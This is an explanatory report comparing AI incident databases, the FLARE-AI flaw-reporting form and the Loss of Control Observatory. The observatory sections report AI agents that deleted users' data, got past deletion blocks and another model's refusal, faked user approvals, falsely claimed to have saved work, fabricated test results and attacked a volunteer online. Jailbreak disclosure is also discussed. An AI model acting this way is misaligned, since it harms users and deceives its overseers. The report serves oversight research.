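AIAAIC works much like the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that both accept submissions from the public, review them and publish their data for free. AIAAIC has a broader scope, covering controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Its records also cover what triggered the news coverage and which ethical issues the case raised. AIAAIC may therefore record a public dispute over a system even when the AI Incident Database's editors have not identified a harmful event.

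The OECD monitor relies on software instead of submissions and editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the process as follows in September 2025:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that involve AI.
2. A small language model removes groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
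3. The models classify each article in a group separately, and the group takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and tags from three of the articles, chosen from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them belong with the new one.

The OECD does not independently verify the entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and they can be inconsistent. On October 30, 2026, the monitor listed an experiment in which an AI agent guided an injection into a live mouse's brain. The summary stated that no harm had been reported, but the monitor's model classified the experiment as an incident because it could have injured "a person or group (here, the animal)". Two entries from the same day give conflicting accounts of the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange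 Binance. One describes hackers using AI to find weaknesses and launder the money, while the other attributes the theft to human attackers "with no AI involvement".

The monitor also counts some product launches as hazards but not others. It did not count Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, but it did count Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Google had restricted access to the model, and nobody had reported any harm.

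### Why the totals differ

The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,697 in September 2026, and the OECD monitor listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards at the end of October. The OECD figure is larger partly because it includes hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two earlier that year, the database had 1,460 incidents and the monitor had 14,530 entries, of which 5,312 were hazards. Even without the hazards, the monitor had more than six times as many entries as the database.

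Much of the remaining difference comes from how each project finds events and decides which articles belong together. The monitor searches a large volume of news every day, while the database depends on what its contributors notice and submit. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days. Coverage of a serious incident can continue for years, through investigations and trials, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The AI Incident Database has no such time limit. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that could help its editors match reports faster by suggesting existing incidents to which a new report might belong.

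| News story | AI Incident Database, under its 2026 rules | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Poland is about to receive AI-enabled military drones; no harm reported | At most an issue, without an incident number | Listed as a hazard |
| A lawsuit follows months after an incident | Another report under the same number | Likely to become a separate entry |
| An article describes a pattern across many cases | Usually an issue, unless it describes a bounded episode | Sometimes listed as if it were a single event |

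All these differences could exist even if both projects knew of the same harms, so the total of 18,712 is not evidence that AI has caused eleven times as much harm as the AI Incident Database suggests. Both totals are probably far below the actual number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some events twice gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, because so many events are never recorded.

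### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. The last two depend on the database, which has to pick up a report and judge that it fits the definition. The other four apply before any editor or software sees the event:

| Filter | What has to happen | Who and what drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | People whom a system harms slowly or slightly, and harm spread thinly over a large group |
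| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | People who do not know that an AI system influenced a decision about them |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Users who saved nothing, and people in sectors that keep few records |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Victims without money for a lawsuit or access to a journalist, and organisations with reasons to stay silent |

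The false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police did not pass the second filter until Anthropic disclosed it. Other cases can fail at several filters. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and no journalist investigates. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

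Nobody knows what share of incidents passes each filter, but the losses can add up quickly. Suppose each of the first four filters lets half through. Out of 1,000 incidents, people would notice 500, connect 250 with AI, record 125 and disclose about 62, or 6%. If the database's own two filters also let half through each, about 16 incidents would end up in the database.

The rates will also differ between types of harm. Suppose a shocking chatbot answer in English has a 90% chance of passing each of the first four filters, and an unfair credit score has a 20% chance. About 66% of the chatbot cases would pass all four, but only 0.16% of the credit cases would. If the two were equally common, the public record would contain roughly 410 chatbot cases for every credit case. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for missing reports, but they help little with a type of harm that never appears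 in the data.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a news-based database can be compared with mandatory reports. US companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, whose data contained more than 500 crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and about 1,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database with a language model and found only four matching incidents for each year. The federal figures include some duplicates, and most of the crashes damaged only property, so few would have made the news. Even so, the comparison suggests that the database missed nearly all crashes of this kind, in a field where accidents are relatively easy to attribute to an automated system.

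### What journalists choose to cover

Databases built from news reports also reflect what the press chooses to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of AI risks varies between countries and, within the United States, with the political leaning of the outlet. The types of risk that received little coverage included failures and limitations of AI systems, as well as privacy and security. A database can therefore gain or lose cases when editors change their priorities, even if the AI systems have not changed. Collecting accounts from users' social media posts avoids some of this selection, but the posts have their own biases.

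Large companies also attract more attention. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. In their data, Alphabet was the only US-listed company linked to more incidents than OpenAI. Wide use of OpenAI's products and heavy press coverage could each explain much of OpenAI's high count.

Language is a problem for all three databases, though probably to different degrees. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases, found that they relied mostly on English-language sources. They do have some wider coverage. The AI Incident Database's source for the Zürich attack was a Swiss article in German, and the OECD monitor's entries from late October 2026 included cases from Bulgaria, Greece and South Korea. The paper also points out that a growing dependence on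 a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist could report. Every account of the 1,331 incidents came from a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or a platform, and none was a child's own.

### What the databases are good for

Some of the databases' achievements do not depend on complete data. According to McGregor, the OECD based its common framework for reporting AI incidents on earlier work to which his team contributed. That framework prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). McGregor has an interest in his database's reputation, but shared definitions and fields would be useful to any later reporting system, however many incidents his own has missed.

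Researchers also use the records to study how AI fails and what happens afterwards. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 news articles from the three databases to classify how organisations, courts and regulators respond to incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracked which received a growing, intermittent or declining share of media coverage. Both studies can reveal types of harm and response that a developer might overlook. The OECD's trends, however, describe what the media reported, which may differ from what happened.

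Journalists can easily overlook that distinction. McGregor counts it as a success that *The Guardian* relied on the database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, treats the same episode as a warning. The analysis was an informal blog post from the database, but four days later the newspaper's headline called it a study. The public clearly wanted an authoritative statement about how common such fraud was, and the database's records could not provide one.

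Delay limits the databases' use as an early warning. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. In September 2026 the database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife, nearly four years after a local television station reported his arrest in October 2022. The OECD monitor normally processes events within four days of their appearance in the news, but it makes errors that an editor might have caught. Both databases rely on news reports, so neither can warn of a failure before journalists cover it.

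The records also contain too little technical detail to explain most failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The logs should include the user's prompts and the agent's written reasoning, which might show whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or followed a malicious one hidden on a web page. Public databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive and nobody has to provide it. In Shumer's case, the technical explanation came from OpenAI.

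Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include more of this evidence and that developers and deployers keep the rest for investigators. Someone who submits a link to a news article usually has none of this evidence. An affected user may have at least the prompts, the agent's messages and a list of what the agent changed.

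## Designing a form and routing the report

People who want to report an AI failure directly need a form to fill in and a recipient who can use their answers. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) identify seven choices that shape any such system. They studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, health care and pesticides, and found that most of these choices have drawbacks.

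| Choice | Options | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety; accountability for harm | Penalties discourage people from admitting mistakes, but without penalties nobody may answer for the harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | More sources give a fuller picture but also more duplicates |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Details of a security flaw can help attackers, while secrecy about a safety hazard prevents learning |
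| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations that expose a hazard, near misses, harm | Early warnings can bury the recipient in product complaints |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary systems may attract few reports; companies can evade vague duties |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Anonymity reduces fear but makes follow-up difficult |
| Action after a report | Sharing or publishing information, audits, regulatory action | The threat of regulatory action can deter voluntary reports |

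### Learning and accountability

The policy goal affects most other design choices. A system built for learning needs people to describe what went wrong, including their own mistakes, while one built for accountability needs evidence against whoever was responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, because a pilot who expects a fine for an error has good reason not to report it.

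US aviation deals with this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator can use the reports to punish people only in exceptional cases. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so these protections do not guarantee participation. Wei and Heim are unsure that the aviation model would suit AI, where companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

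The conflict is probably weaker when the public does the reporting. A user who reports a chatbot's mistake is describing someone else's product and doesn't risk a fine. A public system could therefore pursue accountability without deterring its main reporters, although AI companies might be less willing to help explain the reports.

In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) note that anonymity can suit accountability systems whose reporters bear no responsibility for the incident, but that anonymous reports may be less reliable and impossible to follow up. Following up matters for AI incidents because the recipient may need to ask which settings the reporter used or what came earlier in the conversation. Confidential reporting lets the recipient ask, but reporters have to trust the recipient with their names.

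Enforcement mostly concerns companies, since a law requiring ordinary users to report chatbot failures would be hard to apply. Wei and Heim cite a study of US states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the companies became more careful. A voluntary public system puts no comparable pressure on companies unless its reports reach someone with authority over them.

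Taking reports from several groups can help even when one group supplies most of them. About 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's database, according to one study. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. An AI reporting system that rejected every duplicate would lose such details.

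People also tend to complain to the organisation they dealt with. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, 81% had reported them to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. For AI, the nearest equivalent of the retailer is the deployer, which may be unable to fix the model.

One solution is a single contact point that passes reports on. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the appropriate agency, so callers don't need to know which agency that is.

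### Twelve systems compared

AI has no such contact point. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents before designing their own, FLARE-AI. The 12 included forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, four incident databases or monitors, and channels at security organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They checked most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

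| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Categories of information covered | Allows anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic, through the bug bounty platform HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
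| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

Of the 12 existing forms, only the three marked "yes" in this table allowed anonymity. The number of fields is a poor guide to how much a form covers. MITRE's 53 fields cover fewer categories of information than FLARE-AI's 30, and OpenAI's seven cover more than the AI Incident Database's 19. FLARE-AI covers the most categories, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms have fewer required fields.

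Even long forms can leave out information a developer needs. Most forms have a field for the model's name but no standard place for the version or the means of access. A name such as "Claude" covers several models and versions, which people can use through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products such as Cursor. Recipients also told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know whether a reporter had published a flaw or was about to, because publication makes a fix more urgent. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included that question.

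Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations one by one could take a day or more.

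Many AI researchers did not know these channels existed. They were particularly unlikely to know about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, which are more familiar to software security specialists. Those who find a channel may still have trouble working out what it accepts. For instance, Google defined four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme covered only three.

Simpler channels have other weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried the thumbs-down button in Google's AI product. They could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" but got no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. An ordinary user is more likely to find a thumbs-down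 button than a security form, but the button sends very little information, and only to the company.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI grew out of Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which called for standard flaw reports and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to send them to everyone affected. FLARE-AI provides a standard report and routing software, but it is not a staffed centre that negotiates with companies.

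Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Reporting a flaw with FLARE-AI works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last ends the normal process and brings up directions to the proper authorities.
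2. The software uses the other two answers to choose the type of report: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Questions about an attacker appear only if malicious use is plausible.
3. The reporter identifies the AI system, or selects "unknown", and can add contact details.
4. The reporter selects the kinds of harm involved and describes what happened. Choosing "psychological", for example, brings up narrower options such as harassment. Optional fields cover steps to reproduce the problem, evidence files and plans to publish.
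5. The software turns the answers into a structured file, which the reporter can download.
6. The reporter chooses who should receive it. The software preselects developers, security coordinators and incident databases that seem relevant.

The six core fields are the reporter's identifier, the system, the flaw's classification, a description, the impact categories and the time. The full path has up to 30 fields.

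The file is in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information and can link it to related information elsewhere, such as the developer's page about the model version involved. The labels let a recipient's software find the model's name and the description of the harm without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into other organisations' formats.

The software can use these labels to route reports automatically. If the reporter has tagged a model, it adds the model's developer to the list of recipients. It adds CERT/CC if the report describes a security vulnerability, and incident databases if harm has already happened. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on five companies' models could, in principle, notify all five companies at once.

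The experts' comments changed the form in several ways. An early version required contact information, which would have prevented anonymous reports. The heading "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. Academics pointed out that some failures, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, may look trivial in one conversation but become serious across millions. The form therefore has separate severity ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society.

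FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, so the reporter decides who sees them. This protects reporters but limits what outsiders can learn. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) compares the site to Downdetector, which compiles users' reports of internet outages as they happen. Without a shared store of reports, FLARE-AI cannot show, as Downdetector can, that hundreds of people have met the same failure. A recipient would have to collect and match the reports.

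Even experts may disagree about how to answer the form's opening questions. In the paper's example report, a researcher who extracted part of a model's weights during testing classifies this as harm that has already happened. That is defensible, because the extraction may have broken the company's terms and exposed its confidential information. Another researcher might classify it as a successful test that revealed a vulnerability. The form would route the two reports differently, even though both researchers had found the same flaw.

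### A wrong answer about medicine

An invented case shows how the form might work for a consumer. A woman asks the chatbot on her pharmacy chain's website what to do after missing two blood pressure tablets. The chatbot tells her to take three at once. She does, then faints and cuts her head. Her daughter takes a screenshot of the answer and finds FLARE-AI.

Harm has clearly happened, so the daughter answers "yes" to that question. She is less sure about bad intent, because someone could conceivably use the chatbot to mislead a patient, though nobody did so here. If she answers "no", she gets the form for a real-world incident, while "yes" adds questions about attackers that have little to do with her mother's fall.

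The form then has to establish which system was involved. The daughter knows the pharmacy's name and perhaps the chatbot's nickname, but not which company built the model behind it, so she selects "unknown". She can easily give the date, describe the answer and the injury, select physical harm, and attach her screenshot with a note explaining it. She cannot say whether the training data or the pharmacy's hidden instructions to the chatbot caused the mistake. Academics warned the designers about this problem and suggested making such fields optional and inviting a best guess.

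Her report contains enough for a person to understand what happened, but it doesn't name the model, which is the most useful clue for automatic routing. Without it, the software cannot identify the developer. The software can suggest incident databases because there was harm, but those databases rely mainly on published sources, and nobody has written about this case. The pharmacy chain could find the conversation in its logs and change the chatbot's instructions, but it probably isn't among the recipients, since FLARE-AI's list consists of AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators.

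A researcher could report the same failure far more effectively. Suppose she asks the chatbot about missed doses 50 times, gets the dangerous answer six times and learns from the pharmacy's documentation which model it uses. She can describe how to reproduce the problem, and the software can also send the report to the model's developer. If she gets similar answers from other companies' chatbots, the report can go to their developers as well.

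The 49 experts consulted were mostly people like this researcher. They came from AI developers, safety organisations, security coordinators, incident databases, universities, bug bounty platforms and policy bodies, and none took part as an ordinary consumer. Some security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. This was a good way to find confusing terms and missing options, but it could not show whether someone with no technical training would finish the form, or even know to look for it.

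The designers tried to accommodate such people. Technical terms are defined when the user points at them, the main labels are in plain language, and most fields are optional. These measures make it easier to describe a failure, but a consumer still cannot report information she never had. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help members of the public with limited technical knowledge submit reports.

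The deployer's software could fill that gap. A "report this answer" button in the pharmacy's chatbot could attach the model, its version and a session identifier that leads to the right log. Several developers asked FLARE-AI's designers for a similar feature, an automatic link to the session so that reporters wouldn't have to copy an identifier by hand. If the button also produced a file in a shared format, the daughter could send a copy to an independent recipient. Such a button would be as convenient as a thumbs-down and would provide much of the detail in a researcher's report. But public reporting would then depend on the cooperation of the company, which would have to build the button and reveal which model it uses.

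### Short forms and useful reports

Reporters generally wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough information to judge and reproduce the problem. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, found that almost all of its early submitters disliked filling in many fields. It now offers software connectors that create reports automatically. These help people who run testing tools, but not a pharmacy customer, who has no such tool.

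As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people notice a failure. With a short form, 300 of them send a report, and 60 of the reports contain enough detail for a developer to act on. With a long form, only 80 people send a report, but 60 of the reports are still detailed enough. The long form seems better for the developer, who gets the same number of useful reports and has 220 fewer to read. It would be worse for someone estimating how many people the failure affected, because even a vague report is evidence that something happened. The 80 people who complete the long form are also likely to include a larger share of experts.

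FLARE-AI lets both kinds of reporter use the same form. Someone in a hurry can complete just the core fields, and someone with more evidence can continue. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove the conflict entirely, since some recipients will need information that one form can't reasonably collect. Those recipients will have to contact the reporter, which is harder when the report is anonymous.

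Official templates differ in how much they require at the start. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft begins with open questions, such as what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive causes to a later report. It also requires precise product details, including serial numbers and software versions. CSET's proposal includes technical documentation, and the OECD's has categories of cause, such as overreliance on the system or intentional misuse. These requirements may be reasonable for a company with engineers and logs. A member of the public could answer the Commission's question about what went wrong, but would struggle with much of the rest.

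Collecting information in stages would suit the public better. The pharmacy customer's daughter could send a description and a screenshot immediately, and a recipient who took the case seriously could ask the pharmacy for the model and the log. This would move the technical work to people who can do it, but it requires a recipient with staff and a way to get an answer from the company.

Making reports easy to submit creates more work for the people who receive them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that handling large numbers of reports, many of them not serious, was one of the main challenges for projects like FLARE-AI. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how machine-generated reports have already overloaded security teams at software companies. Automatic routing could make the problem worse,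 because a poor report sent to 12 recipients wastes the time of all of them.

Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that many near-identical reports could arrive with slightly different prompts. They suggested comparing the meaning of reports, since a search for identical wording would miss most of the repeats. A recipient that merges repeats should still record how many it merged. Fifty versions of the missed-tablet question may need only one fix, but they are evidence that the chatbot has given the dangerous answer to many people.

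### What was live at launch, and what came later

FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, as a working demonstration. Anyone could fill in the form, download the report and browse a guide to other reporting channels. The software could also list suitable recipients, but it could automatically deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues said they were still working with developers, coordinators and database operators on the remaining connections.

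This falls well short of the system the paper describes, in which a reporter can choose from dozens of recipients. In July, a researcher whose jailbreak worked on five models would probably still have had to contact most of the developers herself. With FLARE-AI, she could have written one report and attached it to each message, but some companies would still have wanted their own forms.

FLARE-AI's best-documented connection is to CERT/CC, which coordinates fixes for software vulnerabilities through a platform called VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, where specialists review them and contact affected companies if they think it necessary. This connection is most useful for security flaws, and the process may not suit a report about a dangerous answer on blood pressure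 tablets.

Connections of this kind need maintenance. A notice on the *Vulnerability Reporting Form* of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) announced that CISA would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026, and would require all reports to the agency to go through it after November 17. People could still use the older VINCE to reach CERT/CC. FLARE-AI therefore needs a separate connection to VINCE-NT if it is to deliver reports to CISA automatically.

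Several AI developers helped design FLARE-AI, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that it was at an early stage and depended on companies choosing to engage with it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June would require NIST to develop standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database.

When the paper appeared, nobody had measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, and Longpre and colleagues left those questions to future research. Neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives the number of reports submitted, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article a month later contains no usage figures. A count of completed forms would be weak evidence of success, because some might be tests and others might never reach a recipient. A more useful study would ask consumers and researchers to report the same failures through FLARE-AI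 and through companies' own forms, and compare how many people finished, how many reports reached the right organisation and how many contained enough information to reproduce the problem.

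## Finding incidents in users' social media posts

Many users who would never find and fill in a reporting form still post a screenshot when an AI system does something alarming. The Loss of Control Observatory searches X for such posts and counts the incidents they describe. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

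*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its results for October 2025 to March 2026. It defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what its developer or user wants. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. An agent that openly deletes files it was told to keep can therefore count.

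They wanted evidence from ordinary use because laboratory tests of scheming have known weaknesses. Researchers may design a test in a way that encourages bad behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may act differently. Posts on X also come from outside the AI companies, so the observatory doesn't need the companies' cooperation.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Stage | What happens | What remains |
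|---|---|---|
| Search | Software collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First filter | A cheap language model discards posts that seem clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each post with its images and scores it from 0 to 9 | 895 posts with a score of 5 or more |
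| Deduplication | Software groups posts about the same event, and a review corrects the larger groups | 698 incidents |

The search uses more than 1,000 keywords, ranging from technical terms such as "reward hacking" to informal words like "yikes". The informal words bring in many irrelevant posts. The first filter removes most of these but is instructed to keep borderline ones.

The scoring model has the opposite instructions. If two scores seem equally suitable, it should choose the lower one, and if it cannot tell scheming from an ordinary error, it should assume an error. Jokes, advertising, complaints about political bias and behaviour that the user deliberately provoked should score at or near zero. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows apparent misalignment or covertness, and ordinary explanations must be less plausible. A post can still get a 5 if the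 evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in doubt. The evidence for a 7 should convince a sceptical safety researcher.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

Deduplication matters because one dramatic story can produce many posts. An agent's mass deletion of a user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software first groups posts whose summaries share much of their vocabulary. It then merges groups that name the same product and type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fall within 60 days and share at least some wording. This reduced the 895 posts to 690 groups.

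In this second step, if one post resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three may be grouped together even though the first and third describe different events. Six separate deletions by Claude were merged this way. The researchers therefore reviewed every group of three or more posts, apparently with help from Claude Opus 4.6, which they list among their software as the tool for "manual review". They split the six deletions into separate incidents, and after their other corrections the total was 698.

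One of those corrections probably added duplicates. The review split five posts about Replit into five incidents, although the paper appears to describe only two events. Two posts concern the deletion of a production database, two concern the wiping of a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The database case appears to be the one from July 2025, three months before the study period began. The observatory seems to date incidents by when people post about them, so an old story can count as a new incident when someone retells it.

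### A check on 52 posts

To choose a scoring model, the researchers selected 52 posts, some with examples of the behaviours they were looking for and some without. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models each scored every post three times. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences between scores more than small ones. Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

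The two experts' scores agreed at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, the best result of the nine models, and was also the most consistent when it scored the same post again. Averaging its scores with a second model's did not improve the result.

These figures suggest that the model applies the scoring rule much as an expert would, but not that it does so better. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores. Averaging smooths out some individual differences in judgement, so the consensus is easier to agree with than one person's scores. The researchers also chose Opus because it did best on these 52 posts, so its result is probably partly due to luck. Testing it on new posts would give a fairer estimate.

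The check also provides little evidence about how many of the 698 incidents are false positives. Genuine cases are rare among the posts that reach the scoring model, so even a tiny error rate could produce many false ones. Suppose the model wrongly gives a 5 to one in 400 irrelevant posts. Among about 183,000 posts, that would produce roughly 450 false reports, half of the 895 that qualified. A random sample of 52 irrelevant posts would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including such an error. Having experts score 200 random posts from the 895 would be far more informative.

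The check also did not measure how many genuine incidents the first filter discards, or whether Opus judges other companies' models the same way it judges Anthropic's. Some of the posts were about Opus 4.6 itself. Even accurate scoring cannot establish that a screenshot is authentic.

### Scheming or ordinary failure

Most of the cases involve agents that write code or manage someone's files and accounts. Some got around a block on deleting files. Others invented a message from the user approving an action, falsely claimed to have saved work, or made up test results. In the case that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for an attack.

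Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was small or easy to reverse. The more serious losses are weaker evidence of scheming, because an agent may delete a database after misunderstanding an instruction or failing to foresee what a command would do. For some incidents, the evidence is mainly reasoning that the model wrote before acting, which does not always reflect what caused the action.

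The strongest examples are therefore those where the agent's actions are hard to explain as incompetence. Rewriting a request to get past another model's refusal is harder to explain that way than deleting the wrong folder. Even then, a single post rarely includes the whole session or the agent's full instructions, and the missing parts might contain an innocent explanation.

The paper cites a 2025 critique by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who objected that scheming research often produces anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses. They also objected that experimenters push models into misbehaving. The observatory mostly avoids this second problem because the users whose posts it collected were mostly just trying to get work done. Its evidence is still anecdotal, since the 698 posts are individual stories that people chose to tell. The researchers accept this to some extent and suggest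 using the cases to generate hypotheses for controlled experiments. They also treat the cases as proof that certain behaviours occur outside the laboratory, which requires only a few authentic examples.

### Four explanations for a fivefold rise

The observatory counted 65 incidents from October 12 to November 12, 2025, and 319 from February 9 to March 12, 2026, which is 4.9 times as many. In the second period, only 1.7 times as many posts passed the first filter (53,449, up from 31,159), and 1.3 times as many posts mentioned AI with a negative reaction. A general rise in complaints about AI therefore probably doesn't account for the whole increase in incidents.

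In a statistical model, the daily counts grew by about 47% a month. Adjusting for the growing volume of both kinds of post reduced this to roughly 25% a month, but the trend remained clear. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, which leaves four other explanations.

The incident count would rise as people gave agents more tasks, even if the agents behaved exactly as before. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day has ten times as many opportunities to lose a file as someone who gives it one.

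As agents become more capable, the same tendency to ignore instructions could cause damage that users are more likely to post about. For example, an agent with access to a computer may delete a folder, whereas a chatbot may write an unwanted paragraph. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models during the study period.

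Newer models might be more inclined to disobey or deceive in the same situation. This possibility would worry safety researchers most, but the counts alone cannot isolate it. Giving old and new models identical tasks would test it more directly.

Users may have become better at recognising and documenting such behaviour. The comparison with related posts does not rule this out, because it measures how much people post, not how good their evidence is. For example, a developer complaining in October that an agent had lied might have attached a screenshot of one error message, while in March the same developer might have attached the full exchange. Only the second post would be likely to score 5, although the agent had done the same thing both times.

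Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and several could be true at once. Telling them apart would require data on how many tasks people give to agents, and the companies hold that data.

### The count in the summer of 2026

The count did not keep growing at that pace. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina. Headlines focused on this near-doubling, including The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

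But June was low by early spring standards, averaging just over 5 incidents a day compared with about 10 in the last month the paper covered. July averaged just under 10, so it mostly brought the count back to its earlier level. The count reached a new high in the 30 days to August 7, with 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. That was about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. These comparisons assume that the observatory kept its search terms and scoring model the same.

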